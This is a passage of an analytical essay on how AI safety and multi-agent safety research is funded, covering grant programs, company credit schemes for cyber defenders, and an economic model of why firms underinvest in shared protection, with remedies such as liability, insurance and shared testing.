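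Alignment can have priority without getting nearly all the researchers. By rough 2025 figures, moving ten people from the two branches of interpretability to multi-agent safety would have made multi-agent safety 40 to 50 percent larger and interpretability only 3 to 7 percent smaller. Whether this would have helped depends on the people and the projects, but a field of 25 people probably still has important problems that nobody has tried.

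### The $10 million call

On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. The partners were the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one or two years.

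The call covers realistic test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, stronger agent infrastructure, and oversight of deployed groups. One suggested topic is whether a population can change its behavior suddenly as it grows, which Crawley and Tanaka's threshold model would predict.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners set unusually strict exclusions. They ruled out work on the safety of individual agents and solutions that depend on one principal controlling all the agents. They also ruled out simple games unless applicants had a credible way to extend the results to advanced models with tools and memory. Much of the work on programs that read each other's code would fail that condition, as would many of the pricing experiments, at least in their present form. The funders also excluded research on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, although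 they consider it related.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's selection criteria also include "philanthropic fit", which means that commercial interests must be unlikely to solve the problem because of some failure of markets, coordination or incentives. A dashboard that helps a company manage its own agents would not qualify, because the company would pay for it. A method for tracing harm through agents with five different owners might qualify, since each owner could prefer to leave the tracing to someone else. For-profit companies can take part in a project but can't lead it.

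Applications closed on August 8, and the funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. No public list of winners seems to have appeared by early December.

### Other money for safety research

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, is well over three times as large as the June call. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had more than £27 million in February 2026 and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The company said outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organization's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

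The Alignment Project's scope extends beyond single AI systems. In one project that UK AISI describes, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to the alignment and control of advanced AI. The same theory could help people design markets for AI agents.

ARIA provides more money than either fund. Its Safeguarded AI program, which Delaney and colleagues put at £59 million, aims to build AI with mathematical proofs of safety. Scaling Trust has nearly £50 million, so multi-agent research no longer seems short of public money, at least in Britain. But most of the first grants listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are for tools, including secure protocols, manufacturing data and watermarks in robots' movements. Two theory teams are studying AI through cryptography and the mathematics of computation. These projects may make it safer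 for two agents to deal with each other without showing what happens when a million agents interact.

Ten million dollars is also a fairly ordinary sum for AI safety work now. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about the same in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Support for new researchers is much smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each student $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but does not cover tuition or living expenses.

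## Why companies underinvest in shared protection

A company that pays for research on how agents interact, or for defenses that protect everyone, gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists describe this problem using the terms "public good" and "externality". A public good is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others, such as a published fix for a flaw in free software. An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, such as smoke from a factory.

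Andrew Critch thinks externalities are the most likely route to human extinction from AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he worries about many AI systems and owners competing where industry has no natural incentive to keep humanity safe.

### A tool that nobody builds

Suppose a developer could build a tool that finds and shuts down AI-run attacks on hospitals, banks and water companies. The tool would cost $50 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm (a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, for example). Only 2 percent of that harm would fall on the developer, through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its own systems. The developer would be spending $50 million to avoid $20 million in expected losses, so it doesn't build the tool, even though building it would make society $950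 million better off.

More generally, if a tool costs C and prevents harm H, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm, the company will build it only if

sH > C.

Here *s* would have to be above 5 percent. Selling the tool could close the gap if it protected only its buyers. But when the tool shuts down an attacker, every possible victim benefits, so each hospital can hope that others will pay.

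Companies could also share the cost. Five developers that each bear 2 percent of the harm could each pay $10 million and gain $20 million. But if one drops out and the other four go ahead, it gets the $20 million without paying. A group of three is more stable. Each pays $16.7 million, and if one leaves, the other two would each pay $25 million for a gain of $20 million, so they would not go ahead. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, though all five would rather be among the two that pay nothing.

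### Predictions and the record

The share *s* is close to 100 percent when a failure would mainly hurt a company's own products or its own fleet of agents, and much smaller when it would mainly hurt strangers. Companies are therefore likely to pay for coordination within their own fleets and protection of their own products, and to neglect dealings between rival companies' agents, shared standards, and defenses for people who aren't customers.

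The prediction about fleets and products fits the record well. Anthropic's group experiments, for instance, mostly used its own models. Glasswing's corporate partners, which searched both their own systems and open-source software, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own open-source search found 5,500 between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey and doesn't separate flaws in their own systems from flaws in open-source software, so it only suggests that companies with their own systems to protect did most of the searching.

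Dealings between rival companies' agents also get less attention, as predicted. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench Arena but didn't develop any of the models it tests. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it helped pay for the June 2026 funding call. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners launched that call because they expected market forces to solve some multi-agent problems but not others.

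The prediction about standards fits the evidence least well. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, in 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to a new body at the Linux Foundation that it had founded with OpenAI and Block. Google had already given the Linux Foundation a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate, and rivals can use both protocols for free.

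But these protocols also make their sponsors' agents more useful. Standards for tracing an agent to its owner are still mostly drafts. Payment companies moved faster on standards for proving that an agent had permission to spend, probably because they and their banks bear some of the cost of fraud. So companies do build shared standards, but mainly where the standards bring them business or reduce their own losses.

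### Credits, pledges and cash

More than $1 billion of support has been announced, which seems to conflict with the prediction that companies neglect people who aren't customers, but most of it is credits rather than money. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic separately donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced another $35 million in credits. StateScoop reports a further program that gives credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

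OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits the largest sum, $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, along with training and support. It prioritizes essential services and organizations with small security budgets. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, makes grants separately.

| Program | Sum | Form | Terms or status |
|---|---|---|---|
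| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | Participants pay standard prices after the preview |
| Anthropic, open-source donations | $4 million | Cash | Donated by April 2026 |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | For organizations that help secure open-source projects |
| Anthropic, state and local governments | Up to $15 million | Credits | Smaller governments can apply |
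| OpenAI, Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and support | Meant to be used within six months of September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants | Not yet final when announced |

Credits make up 97 percent of Anthropic's $154 million. OpenAI's commitment isn't cash either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form doesn't guarantee eligibility or funding.

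A dollar of credit may cost the company much less than a dollar. If running the model costs 40 cents for each dollar charged and defenders use half the credits, $1 billion in credits would cost the company $200 million. It would cost more if computing power were so scarce that defenders using credits displaced paying customers.

More importantly, credits can't buy the scarce human time needed to fix flaws. Finding flaws is cheap. After the preview, Mythos Preview costs at most $125 per million tokens, so the search in which 45 agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens would cost no more than about $3,400, or $13 per flaw. Suppose maintainers then had 5,000 flaws to fix, slightly more than Anthropic's November backlog, and each took two days. At 250 working days a year, that would take 40 person-years, or $6 million at $150,000 per person-year. That is tiny compared with the credits but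 more than Anthropic's cash donations. Money alone might not be enough, because few people know the older programs well.

Anthropic's free scanner has the same limitation, because Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) does report, though, that outside testers judged only one of the 97 serious findings they assessed from an early version to be invalid.

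OpenAI's program includes more human help, pairing access with training for public agencies and water systems. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits and technical assistance after attacks on US water systems. It says teams used that support to develop patches and confirm that they worked while the water systems kept running. This shows that access can protect people who aren't customers, but on a much smaller scale than the headline figure.

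The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged much more than it has spent. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, and has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience. The $130 million in resilience grants is about 0.5 percent of that pledge. Some of the grant money will go to research on how AI affects young people, which is worthwhile but doesn't defend against attackers.

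### Why companies help at all

Security is partly a way to win customers. In the example, if giving the tool away brought the developer $35 million in later profits, its total gain would be $55 million and it would build the tool. Under its policy on government access, OpenAI offers verified government defenders one level of Daybreak access at half price and a more advanced level at the full commercial price. Anthropic's corporate customers pay the ordinary price to scan their code with Mythos 5, according to The Next Web (2026).

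Selling security can do a lot of good, but it steers companies toward defenses that run on their own models. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model. The program could help them design a vaccine, but it wouldn't pay for a factory to make it or for air filters in schools.

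Companies also help because they depend on the same software. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* notes that both Anthropic and Google rely heavily on open-source projects, which volunteers often run. This dependence raises *s* for widely used code but barely raises it for a town's water system.

Companies can also improve their reputations by funding shared protection. OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, while it was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Concern for reputation can motivate large commitments, but it may weaken when public attention moves elsewhere.

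Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for founding Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They say it is unclear how this affects the companies' research priorities, and that rising financial stakes may make the companies more driven by profit. Values do seem to have some effect, since senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind have served on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, even though the work it supports may never earn either company anything.

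In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who runs the OpenAI foundation's resilience program, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He writes that the foundation expects to concentrate on organizations with fewer resources because large companies can afford to protect themselves.

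A company's foundation doesn't need to earn a return on its grants, so it can pay for things the company wouldn't. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* describes a grant from OpenAI itself for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. Because a corporate foundation's wealth depends on the company's success, it may still be reluctant to fund work that could hurt the company, such as research that helps victims sue AI developers.

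Overall, the evidence fits a weaker version of the prediction, in which companies give away their own products fairly freely but provide much less cash for work those products can't do. It contradicts the stronger claim that they do nothing for people who aren't customers.

### Further obstacles

Competition raises the real cost of the $50 million tool. If the same engineers and chips could instead bring in $80 million by speeding up the next model, the developer would build the tool only if it stood to bear more than 8 percent of the harm. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, calls this a collective action problem. Every developer might agree to put some AI labor into defense if the others did, but none wants to fall behind by doing it alone.

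When interactions between two companies' agents cause failures, no one is clearly responsible. Suppose such failures would cause $10 million in losses and either company could prevent them for $3 million. Each company expects to pay for 20 percent of the losses, or $2 million, so neither acts. Prevention would save them $4 million together, so both would benefit from splitting the $3 million cost. But ten companies form 45 pairs, and negotiating a separate deal for each pair could cost more than the deals were worth.

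Competition law can make such negotiations harder, though it often allows companies to cooperate on standards. Several leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly to make cooperation on safety easier. Governments can also remove legal doubts, as the US Congress did in 2015 when it temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law for exchanging information about cyber threats. Competition law therefore seems a smaller obstacle than the lack of a reason to cooperate, although cautious lawyers can still delay a joint test.

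Liability is weak when victims can't trace an agent or its owner can't pay, and this lowers *s*. Liability can also discourage research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may be more likely to lose a negligence case if it knew how its product might be unsafe. A developer that tested its agents against a rival's and found a problem would have created evidence against itself. Legal protection for companies that promptly report and fix the problems they find would reduce this disincentive.

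Some standards pay off only if others adopt them. Suppose ten companies can each adopt an identity standard for $3 million, and each adopter gains $500,000 for every other company that adopts it. If all ten adopt, each comes out $1.5 million ahead. But the first to adopt loses $3 million if nobody follows, and a company gains only if at least seven others join. Once everyone has joined, no company benefits from leaving. A standard like this may need only help getting started, whereas the $50 million tool needs someone to keep paying for it.

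### Matching remedies to causes

No single remedy fits all these causes.

| Cause | Remedies that address it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most benefits go to others | Public and philanthropic funding, purchase commitments | Funders have to choose what to support |
| Companies don't pay for harm they cause | Liability, insurance | Victims must be able to trace the harm |
| Careful companies fall behind | Legal duties, reserved AI labor | Some rivals may be out of reach |
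| Nobody owns failures between companies | Shared test facilities | Finding a failure doesn't fix it |
| A standard pays only if others adopt it | Legal duties, commitments by large buyers | An early standard may be a bad one |

Public or philanthropic funding is the most direct remedy for underinvestment in a public good. In the example, the developer gains $20 million from the work, so a funder would have to offer only a little over $30 million of the $50 million cost. The developer has a reason to understate its gain, but even paying the full cost would be worthwhile.

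Some charitable funding is substantial. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) is giving $100 million over five years for security and emerging technology, including protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals. That averages $20 million a year, less than the shortfall for one such tool. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, started a responsible AI program and has raised $1.75 million of its $10 million goal, mostly from Anthropic. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. These sums could pay for many open-source maintainers but not for much physical defense.

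A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone makes it and it works. Several governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, in a program that started in 2009. Purchase commitments could also work for masks, ultraviolet lamps or other vaccines, because a buyer can specify in advance what they must do. Large buyers could also promise to use only AI agents that meet an identity standard, which would give developers a reason to adopt the standard early.

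Liability would lead the developer to build the tool if it raised *s* above 5 percent. But liability raises *s* only for harm that the developer might have to pay for. If criminals use another company's open-weight model, making this developer liable for its own models gives it no reason to protect the criminals' victims. Liability is therefore better at making companies careful with their own products than at getting them to defend everyone.

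Insurers have a broader interest in prevention because they cover many victims. An insurer covering 10 percent of the harm in the example would save $100 million in claims by paying $50 million for the tool. Fire insurers helped pay for early testing of electrical products at Underwriters Laboratories, which Zaremba cites as part of how society made electricity safe. But insurers lose this incentive if they exclude AI-related claims, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them do so in some policies.

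Shared test facilities would help with failures that arise when different companies' models interact. A government laboratory could run two developers' unreleased models together without showing either company the other's model, which would reduce worries about both trade secrets and competition law. The UK and US institutes have jointly assessed one model, Kimi K3, and the next step would be to test several models together. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body would still need money and people to fix the problems it found.

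Legal duties reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because every company the law covers has to meet them. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to test their agents with competitors' agents or pay for anyone else's defense. A law requiring either would need a clear standard and would have to cover foreign developers that sell to the same customers.

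*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* proposes that developers reserve a share of their AI labor for defense, safety research and better governance. A developer running 100,000 agents could assign 5,000 of them to securing outsiders' software, and the help would grow with the company. The essay suggests writing the commitment into a company's charter or giving a safety-focused group control of the reserved share. Developers could coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum so that none carried the burden alone. They would also have to agree on what counts as defense, or a company could meet its quota by securing its own products.

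The essay cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. A future promise would be more credible if outside auditors could check the company's computing records and if executives racing to finish the next model had no control over the reserved share.
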